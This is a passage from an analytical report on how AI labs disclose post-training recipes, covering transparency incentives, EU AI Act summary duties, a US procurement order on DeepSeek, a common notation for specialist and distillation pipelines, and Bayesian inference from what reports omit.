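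Companies that sell models to other businesses have a different reason to be open. A bank that builds a service on a model takes on some of the model's legal and technical risks, and may ask how the developer trained it. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers on the transparency index, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM advertises its Granite models partly on trust, contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency did not suit companies focused on business customers.

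Another commercial reason for openness is feedback from outside developers. Lambert explains that Chinese technology companies such as Meituan, which runs a delivery service, release a general model to get this feedback, then keep fine-tuned versions for their own products. This explains why they release weights, but not why they would write a detailed report, since developers can give feedback on a model without knowing how many specialists the company trained.

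### Legal risk

Legal risk should make developers more guarded about their data sources than about their methods. A rights holder who wants to sue needs to know that a developer used certain books or articles, which details such as the learning rate don't reveal. Wan and colleagues name copyright lawsuits as a reason developers keep training data secret, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Of the 13 companies they scored, only IBM named its licensed data sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

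Disclosing that training text came from another model carries a further legal risk. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of breaching its terms of service by training on Claude's outputs. A lab that said it had trained on those outputs would give Anthropic evidence of a breach, whereas a lab that used an open-weight model with a permissive licence can usually say so safely. If legal risk affects what developers disclose, one would expect them to name open-weight models as sources much more often than closed ones.

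Developers do name open models whose output they trained on. Ai2 names Qwen and DeepSeek models as sources for Olmo 3, and NVIDIA discloses its use of DeepSeek's models. Zhipu names a closed model, GPT-5.2, but only as a test of which problems were solvable, not as a source of text to imitate. These reports could look the same whether the developers hid their use of a closed model's text or never trained on any, so an unnamed teacher isn't evidence that a lab breached a closed model's terms.

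### Messy histories

Some omissions may have no strategic purpose. Timbers said on Interconnects that the most complicated part of a specialist's recipe is "writing down the history and tracing everything". Developers keep updating the base model and the RL setup, then run RL again. Suppose a team starts six runs, abandons two because of a faulty reward, and uses a third only to generate SFT data. The released weights come from the other three. A report that shows only those three runs is accurate about the weights, but someone who followed it would lack the SFT data.

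If developers reconstruct their recipes in this way, their reports should contain ambiguities and small contradictions as well as gaps, and they do. Reflection gives two totals for Beam's rollouts, and Zhipu places cross-stage distillation "throughout" the process in one chapter and at the end in another. Moonshot leaves it unclear whether visual RL was a training step or an experiment. These inconsistencies probably arose because several people wrote different chapters about work that changed over time. A company that wanted to mislead rivals would gain little from them.

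A developer that has kept track of the messy parts of a training run can still choose to report them. Microsoft AI, for example, says that it restarted its science and mathematics run several times and explains why.

### How organisation shapes the recipe

A post-training recipe can depend on how the developer organises its staff. When a developer trains specialist models, a mathematics team and a coding team can each choose their own data, set their own rewards and run RL without waiting for the other. Timbers saw this as an easy way to use a larger organisation. A recipe with ten specialists may therefore partly reflect how the company divided up its staff, even where the skills would have trained well together in one model.

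Lambert's example of the opposite is Olmo 3. Ai2 had applied Tülu 3's three-stage recipe to Olmo 2 a month after publishing it. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared, Ai2 added reasoning to that recipe rather than rebuilding it around large-scale RL. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, which Lambert considered late for a reasoning model. He said the work had strained Ai2's organisational capacity, and that the recipe was "just kind of stuck" without a major change in the organisation.

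Ai2 may have preferred the three clear stages in the Olmo 3 paper partly on technical grounds, as a reader might reasonably infer. Lambert thinks R1-style recipes can keep improving for longer, but he wasn't sure one would have helped models as small as Olmo 3, which have between 7 and about 30 billion parameters. Ai2's organisation and the size of its models both favoured the simpler recipe, so it isn't possible to tell from this example how much each contributed.

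His claim that papers never state the role of the organisation very explicitly is mostly right. Microsoft AI writes that keeping its specialists separate let it develop them in parallel, and NVIDIA attributes the mismatch between Ultra's student and some of its teachers to parallel development. Neither says how many people worked on each specialist or whether the division into specialists matched the division into teams. An organisation chart would help settle this, but of the companies on the transparency index, only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed one.

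In his notes from China, Lambert suggests that culture affects how large such an organisation can grow. Many core contributors at Chinese labs are students, and he found them more willing to do unglamorous work and less attached to their own ideas. He had also heard of a US lab paying a leading researcher to stop complaining that an idea had been left out of the final model. If he is right, Chinese labs should find it easier to run many specialists and merge them. But the evidence is anecdotal, and a reader who works at one of the labs replied that rivalry between them is real and people may have hidden it from a visitor.

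### Whether Chinese labs share more detail

On Interconnects, Timbers gave two examples of details he found missing from NVIDIA's and Microsoft's reports: filtering problems by difficulty, and changing the sampling temperature during training. Lambert then said that Chinese labs are much more willing to share very fine technical details.

The GLM-5 report supports Lambert. Zhipu gives its difficulty filter, group size and limits on probability changes, and explains how a slightly inconsistent attention operation ruined its RL runs, which is a more specific failure than most developers would admit to. But Timbers's examples separate the two countries less clearly than he suggested. Microsoft describes how models in four tiers of ability rated the difficulty of its problems, and the temperature schedules come from older Moonshot and Zhipu reports, not from those on K2.5 and GLM-5.

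NVIDIA also discloses more in its documentation than in its main report. The documentation for Nemotron 3 Super gives detailed settings for each RL stage, including the length limits that Zhipu's GLM-5 report leaves out. Zhipu's report is still unusually detailed, even by the standards of Chinese labs. Of the others, StepFun introduces its specialists in one sentence, and DeepSeek refers readers to older reports for V4's RL settings.

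The claim is easier to defend if the comparison is with closed American labs. For basic information about the model, including its architecture and the models it derives from, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned 75 per cent of the index's points, Anthropic 25 per cent, and OpenAI and Google none. Meta, an American company that released its model's weights, also earned 75 per cent. Releasing weights also makes the architecture public, so the difference probably reflects open weights more than nationality.

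### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to keep technical documentation, including a description of the training process, and give it to regulators on request. Providers must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to use it properly. Neither document has to be public, so the law can require a fuller account of a recipe than the public sees.

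The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from these two duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach that level after training on about 16 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. The largest open-weight models may therefore not be exempt.

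Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption for open models does not cover this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a compulsory form that covers all training data, from pre-training to alignment and fine-tuning. One section covers synthetic data generated by other models and used directly for training, "in particular through model distillation or model alignment". Providers must name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate this data and describe any others, including their own unreleased models.

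These rules should reveal some facts that reports on the recipes of 2026 omit. A developer that ran SFT on text from a competitor's model would have to name that model. Developers would also have to describe unreleased specialists that wrote training text. The form mentions AI feedback in RL, so it may cover some of the judges that Microsoft leaves unnamed. It excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so it probably doesn't cover Zhipu's use of GPT-5.2 to filter problems. On-policy distillation is harder to classify because the teacher only scores the student's text. The section names distillation, but its fields refer to models that "generate" data.

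A developer can avoid naming a teacher model by downloading a free collection of reasoning examples the model wrote and reporting it as a public dataset. The developer has to name the dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that kind used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A million reasoning examples of 10,000 tokens each total 10 billion tokens, so a general description would be enough.

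The form reveals little about the rest of a recipe. It does not require developers to disclose the data mixture, and it offers only three size ranges for text, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It also has no questions about training stages, rewards or the number of specialists. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate data and train their models.

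According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty began on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market got two more years to comply. Enforcement started on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that four passed their assessment, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and that the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed.

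Providers published more summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* lists MiniMax as the only Chinese provider with a summary. The lab's table of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also includes summaries from ByteDance and for DeepSeek-V4, so these apparently came to light later. DeepSeek-V4 received D+ on both scales. The threat of fines seems to have produced more summaries, but such low grades suggest that some still give readers little information.

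### The US order on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that may give some developers a new reason not to name a teacher model. The order requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It also covers other companies' products and services developed using DeepSeek "implementations", according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the ban discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

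It is unclear whether a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs counts as a product developed using DeepSeek. A narrow reading would cover only products that run a DeepSeek model. The government's stated concerns support that reading, since they include servers in China and the possibility that China could obtain sensitive data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). A model that learned from DeepSeek's text but runs on American servers sends nothing to China, though a cautious procurement officer might still reject it.

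That uncertainty alone could influence what developers write. This is an inference from the order's wording, and no developer has said it changed a report because of the order. NVIDIA and Ai2 both disclosed their use of DeepSeek's models before the order became public, so their reports can't show its effect. If later American reports stop mentioning DeepSeek, the developers may have either hidden the teacher or replaced it.

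Replacing a teacher model such as DeepSeek's would often be safer than leaving its name out of the technical report. If an American company used such a model to generate training text and also offers its own model in Europe, it has to name the teacher in the public summary the EU requires, which US procurement officers can read too.

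## How to compare and weigh reports

Readers who want to compare two recipes have to work with what the developers published, but they can do better than putting two diagrams side by side. They can write every recipe in the same notation, grade each claim by how far an outsider could check it, estimate how much they can infer from a missing statement, and use a developer's older reports to fill gaps in its newer ones.

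### One notation for six recipes

The notation needs only a few symbols:

- SFT(D) is supervised fine-tuning on data D, and RL(d) is reinforcement learning on domain d.
- Text(T→S) is trace distillation from teacher T to student S, and OPD(T→S) is on-policy distillation.
- n × {…} means that the developer ran the steps in braces on n separate copies of the model.
- "Then" gives the order, and an empty pair of brackets marks something the developer does not state.

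Readers should not fill the empty brackets with whatever other developers usually do, because that makes recipes look more alike than the evidence allows. They should also check the order of the stages. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a model meant to run on a user's own device, introduces post-training as a sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation. But the numbered list just below, which is the better guide to the order, gives SFT, then OPD(T→S), then RL. DeepSeek put RL before distillation for V4, a difference readers would miss if they relied on the introductory sentence in *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

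The K3 row in the table relies on *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* and Diogenes's notes, *Kimi K3*, so an empty bracket there may mark a detail that Moonshot's own report includes but these two sources omit.

| Model | Specialists | Steps that produce the released model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 × {SFT(domain), then RL(domain)} |, then OPD(specialists→S) |
| GLM-5 | × { }, which probably wrote some SFT examples | SFT(general), then RL(reasoning), then RL(agentic), then RL(general), then OPD(earlier checkpoints→S) |
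| Kimi K2.5 | × { }, which wrote some SFT examples | Text(K2, K2 Thinking and specialists→S), then RL(text and images), with RL(Agent Swarm) at |
| Kimi K3 | SFT, then 9 × {RL(domain at one effort level)} |, then OPD(9 specialists→S) |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 3 × {RL(domain)}, with restarts in one | Text(3 specialists→S) |
| Beam | 2 × {SFT(domains), then RL(domains)} | SFT(both specialists' data) with Text(2 specialists→S), then OPD(2 specialists→S) |

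V4, K3 and Beam now look much the same. Each developer trained specialists separately, then distilled them into one student on the student's own text. The numbers of specialists still differ, but developers count them in such different ways that the difference means little. For Beam, Reflection added a step before distillation, fine-tuning the student on data that included text from both experts. DeepSeek doesn't say what V4's student had learned before distillation, so it may have done something similar.

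Three differences between the recipes remain. MAI-Thinking-1's final model learned from text its specialists wrote, without the specialists scoring text it wrote itself. GLM-5's teachers are successive checkpoints of one model, while the teachers for V4, K3 and Beam were separate copies. K2.5 learned from specialists' text before its main RL stage, whereas the recipes for V4, K3 and Beam end with distillation. This third difference is the least certain, because it holds only if Moonshot left no final step out of its K2.5 report.

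Filling in the table also requires reading past a report's overview. In the overview of *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection lists general tool use among the skills of its agentic expert. Later, the report explains that the RL tasks for general tool use went to the alignment expert, and that the agentic expert was trained on only some of the SFT examples. A reader who relied on the overview would therefore list those RL tasks under the wrong expert.

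### Grading the claims

Some entries in the table have better support than others. The grades below run from what outsiders can test themselves to what a developer leaves out. An ablation compares runs that differ in one part, which the developer has removed or replaced.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkable from released files | Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the conversation |
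| Supported by an ablation | Top-k distillation worked better than the sampled version in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* |
| Stated with a number | The distillation batches in *Motif 3* contained 512 rollouts |
| Stated without a number | The sampled version of OPD often makes training unstable, according to DeepSeek |
| Only drawn | How K2.5's scores on image tasks rise with RL compute |
| Absent | How Moonshot combined K2.5's domain experts, if they were separate models |

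Claims about post-training seldom earn the top grade. Moonshot's account of how it trained K3 is a partial exception, because anyone with the weights can partly test it. The launch post, *Kimi K3*, warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass back all of its earlier reasoning. A tester can run K3 with and without its full earlier reasoning and compare the output. If the output is worse when reasoning is missing, that fits Moonshot's account but doesn't prove it, and if it is no worse, there is reason to doubt the account.

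It helps to check which model the developer used for an ablation. Moonshot measured Toggle's savings on K2 Thinking, an earlier model, so the result supports the method but doesn't measure its effect in K2.5. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an ablation. In *Kimi K2.5*, for example, text scores rose after visual RL, but more RL on text might have raised them too. Reflection made a more direct comparison for Beam and found that SFT on data from both experts wasn't enough to recover the performance of both, so it added distillation.

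Numbers are easier to compare than phrases, but a secondary source can misreport what produced them. Moonshot's launch post says that K3's architecture and better training and data recipes together produced a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) attributes the same gain to the architecture alone, so its readers could conclude that the training recipe contributed nothing. Grades should therefore be based on the developer's own wording where it is available.

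The grades measure how well outsiders can check a claim, so a claim with a low grade may still be true. A comparison can be no stronger than the weaker of the two claims it rests on. For example, DeepSeek gives a formula for V4's distillation, but the claim that K3 uses the same kind of distillation depends on two outside readings.

### How much silence reveals

Some developers say what they have left out. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* lists four stages (SFT, RL on several domains, the training of twelve specialists, and MOPD) and describes the data mixtures of the first two as "outside the scope of this report". A report that doesn't mention a step at all is harder to interpret, because the developer may have skipped the step or chosen not to describe it.

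Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the two. Suppose that, before opening a report, a reader thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the lab uses specialists. Suppose also that a lab with specialists would fail to mention them 0.4 of the time, while a lab without them never claims to have them. If the report doesn't mention specialists, the chance that the lab uses them is

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.24 / 0.64 = 0.375.

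After finding no mention of specialists, the reader goes from thinking them likely to thinking them somewhat unlikely, but more than one in three labs whose reports don't mention specialists would still have them. If only 10% of labs with specialists would leave them out of a report, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13. These numbers are invented, but the answer depends heavily on how often developers omit this kind of fact.

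The rate of omission varies with the type of document. Moonshot's launch post for K3 mentions SFT only to say when K3 began training with low-precision weights. It omits specialists, teachers and distillation, although the report that followed eleven days later described nine teachers. If 95 per cent of launch posts for models trained with specialists leave them out, an omission lowers the chance that specialists were used only from 0.60 to about 0.59. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026), an article on DeepLearning.AI's site written before the report came out, sensibly listed K3's training methods and number of active parameters as undisclosed.

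A reader can estimate how likely a full report is to mention something from how the developer treats similar matters. Reflection describes its two experts over dozens of pages, so silence about a third would probably mean there wasn't one. StepFun introduces all its specialists in one sentence, so leaving one out would be very weak evidence that it didn't exist.

### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot's report on K2.5 mentions both in-house experts that wrote some of the SFT text and "domain experts" in RL. But its account of post-training never mentions MOPD or explains how Moonshot combined the domain experts into one model, if they were separate models. "Domain experts" may also be a loose name for groups of tasks in a single run, in which case there was nothing to combine.

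The calculation therefore has to be about MOPD. With the same invented numbers, the chance that Moonshot used it for K2.5 is 0.375 after the silence. But a starting estimate of 0.6 is probably too high, because Xiaomi had only recently named the method and few developers had described using it. Starting from 0.3 gives about 0.15.

Six months later, according to the outside readings, Moonshot reported nine teachers and MOPD for K3. This is some evidence that Moonshot had also used MOPD for K2.5. Suppose that a lab that had used MOPD once had a 0.9 chance of using it in its next major model, and that a lab that hadn't had a 0.6 chance of adopting it in those six months. The K3 report then multiplies the odds that K2.5 used MOPD by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the chance from 0.375 to 0.47, or from 0.15 to 0.20 with the lower starting estimate.

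So the two reports fit both explanations. Moonshot may have really changed its recipe, replacing expert-written text and joint RL with MOPD. Or it may have already used MOPD for K2.5 and left it out of a report that concentrated on visual training and Agent Swarm. Better evidence would include:

- A direct comparison by Moonshot of K3's post-training with K2.5's, like the one DeepSeek makes between V4 and V3.2.
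- An account of how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.6, which DeepSeek lists among the leading open models in its V4 report. If Moonshot already used MOPD for K2.6, the period in which it could have switched would be shorter.
- Dated records of the training software, showing when it could first handle several teachers.
- A revised K2.5 report, or a detailed recollection by someone who worked on the model.
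- The weights of K2.5's in-house experts, so that testers could compare their token probabilities with K2.5's.

K3's higher benchmark scores wouldn't show that its post-training recipe is better than K2.5's. K3 has more than twice as many parameters and a new architecture, so it could well have scored higher even with the same recipe.

### Reading a developer's reports together

An earlier report can fill some of the gaps in a later one. DeepSeek writes that V4's post-training pipeline "largely mirrored" V3.2's, and that DeepSeek adapted the V3.2 pipeline to train V4's specialists. A reader can therefore use V3.2's six domains as a first guess at V4's, provided the table marks them as inherited, since they are less certain than facts reported about V4 itself.

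The word "largely" allows for changes beyond the switch from mixed RL to distillation, and DeepSeek describes several. V3.2 lost its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. V4 keeps all of it in conversations that involve tools, so its agentic training would probably need examples in which the reasoning builds up over many turns. V4 also has a new format for tool calls, and during post-training DeepSeek taught it to work with some weights stored in four bits. Each of these changes could make a setting from V3.2 unsuitable for V4, even though none is a new stage.

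When a reader assumes that settings carry over from an earlier report, each setting is more reliable on its own than the complete recipe is. If each of ten settings has a 90 per cent chance of being unchanged, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are unchanged is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

A word can also change meaning between reports from the same company. In the abstract of *Kimi K2*, Moonshot highlights a "joint" RL stage. For K2.5, "joint" means text and images together, but K2 was a text-only model, so the word must have meant something else there. A reader of both reports could easily mistake the two stages for one continuing method.

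### Recipes that look identical

This notation is coarse enough to hide real differences between recipes. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for engineering work with four specialised teachers, and *Motif 3* describes a model with seven. Apart from the number of teachers, both recipes have the same last step in this notation, OPD(specialists→S), and both reports call it multi-teacher on-policy distillation, but the losses are quite different.

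Motif's developers use the sampled version of OPD, although their software can compare whole distributions. The Micius-Flash developers use forward KL on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one "tail":

loss = Σ T(v) log (T(v) / S(v)) + (1 − m_T) log ((1 − m_T) / (1 − m_S)).

The sum runs over the 32 tokens. T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and m_T and m_S are their total probabilities for those tokens.

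Suppose the teacher gives a useful next token a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.01. In Motif's method, the student samples that token about once in every 100 times it reaches this point. The other 99 times, the sampled token gets an advantage of about −0.35, assuming the student's probabilities for the other tokens are in the same proportions as the teacher's. This signals that the sampled token was too likely but doesn't identify the token that should be more likely. In the Micius-Flash method, the useful token adds 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01), or about 1.02, to the loss every time the student reaches this point.

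"Top-k distillation" can mean different things. The OvisOCR3 developers use the student's k most probable tokens, while the Micius-Flash developers use the teacher's. The OvisOCR3 loss therefore leaves out any token that the student ranks below its top k, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

Whether such differences matter depends on the model. For OvisOCR3, top-k distillation helped most on document parsing and general text recognition, while NVIDIA found no such benefit for its far larger model. The notation can't show whether a difference matters, but it can help readers find one. If two recipes still differ after a reader has removed the names and converted the counts, the difference is probably real, unless it depends on a detail that a report leaves out. Recipes that look identical in the notation may still differ in ways that affect the result.

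### How much detail a comparison needs

Predicting performance takes more than a list of steps. Earlier experiments showed that the outcome of distillation depends on how the developer trained the teachers, where the student started and how it balanced the domains. Measurements taken before a run can also be more useful than a description of it. While training Beam's alignment expert, Reflection predicted how much each part of the reward would improve with the equation

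dR/dt = c σ_R,

where R is the average reward, σ_R is the spread of rewards among rollouts on the same prompt, and c is a constant that Reflection estimated from one run. The smaller the spread, the slower the progress. Across 318 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions from the best result in several attempts had a correlation of only 0.46.

Outsiders would need the checkpoint from just after SFT to repeat this, and the constant might not hold for another lab's training software. Without that checkpoint, the next best evidence is the scores of the teachers and of the student before consolidation. Identical steps in two recipes are not enough to predict similar scores.

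Repeating the work requires the most detailed comparison. Motif's developers used 512 rollouts per distillation update, one for each prompt, and lowered the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000003. Reflection also used 512 prompts, but with eight rollouts each, or 4,096 in total. Reflection kept the learning rate at 0.000003 after a short warm-up and compared the models' full distributions, which took about as long as comparing single tokens. Another team could set up either distillation step from details like these, but it would still need the prompts and the teacher models.

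For safety, it matters which teacher trained the model on which tasks. Reflection gives the probability that each expert scores a rollout. The alignment expert scores all the safety prompts, and the agentic expert scores all the coding, terminal and search tasks. For some tool-use tasks, the agentic expert scores a rollout with probability 0.6 and the alignment expert with probability 0.4.

This arrangement can affect how readily the model acts without asking. Suppose the next token determines whether the model uses a tool at once or checks with the user first, and that the agentic expert would act at once 90 per cent of the time and the alignment expert 30 per cent. Under the reverse KL that Reflection uses, the student that best matches both experts acts at once about 73 per cent of the time. With equal shares, it would do so about 66 per cent of the time. The table would list both recipes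 as OPD(2 specialists→S).

The amount of safety data is a poor guide to the result. Safety examples make up 1.62 per cent of the alignment expert's SFT examples and only 0.18 per cent of the tokens, yet Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. To check whether merging had left the model behaving like one expert or the other depending on the style of the prompt, Reflection hid hard reasoning problems in ordinary conversations and found no significant loss of performance. This doesn't test whether the model stays safe during a terminal task, which Reflection's separate evaluations of agentic safety address more directly. When judging safety, readers should give such test results more weight than any similarity between recipes.

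How detailed a comparison must be to judge originality depends on what a developer claims to have invented. Xiaomi claims to have introduced a multi-teacher version of on-policy distillation. With a single domain and no added outcome reward, the formula in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* reduces to ordinary on-policy distillation, so the claim rests on the number of teachers and how they divide the prompts, which even a coarse notation shows. Checking a claim to have invented a new loss requires comparing the formulas, and checking one about an engineering method requires still finer detail. For example, Reflection notes that DeepSeek used the same shortcut for handling the teachers' full distributions in V4.
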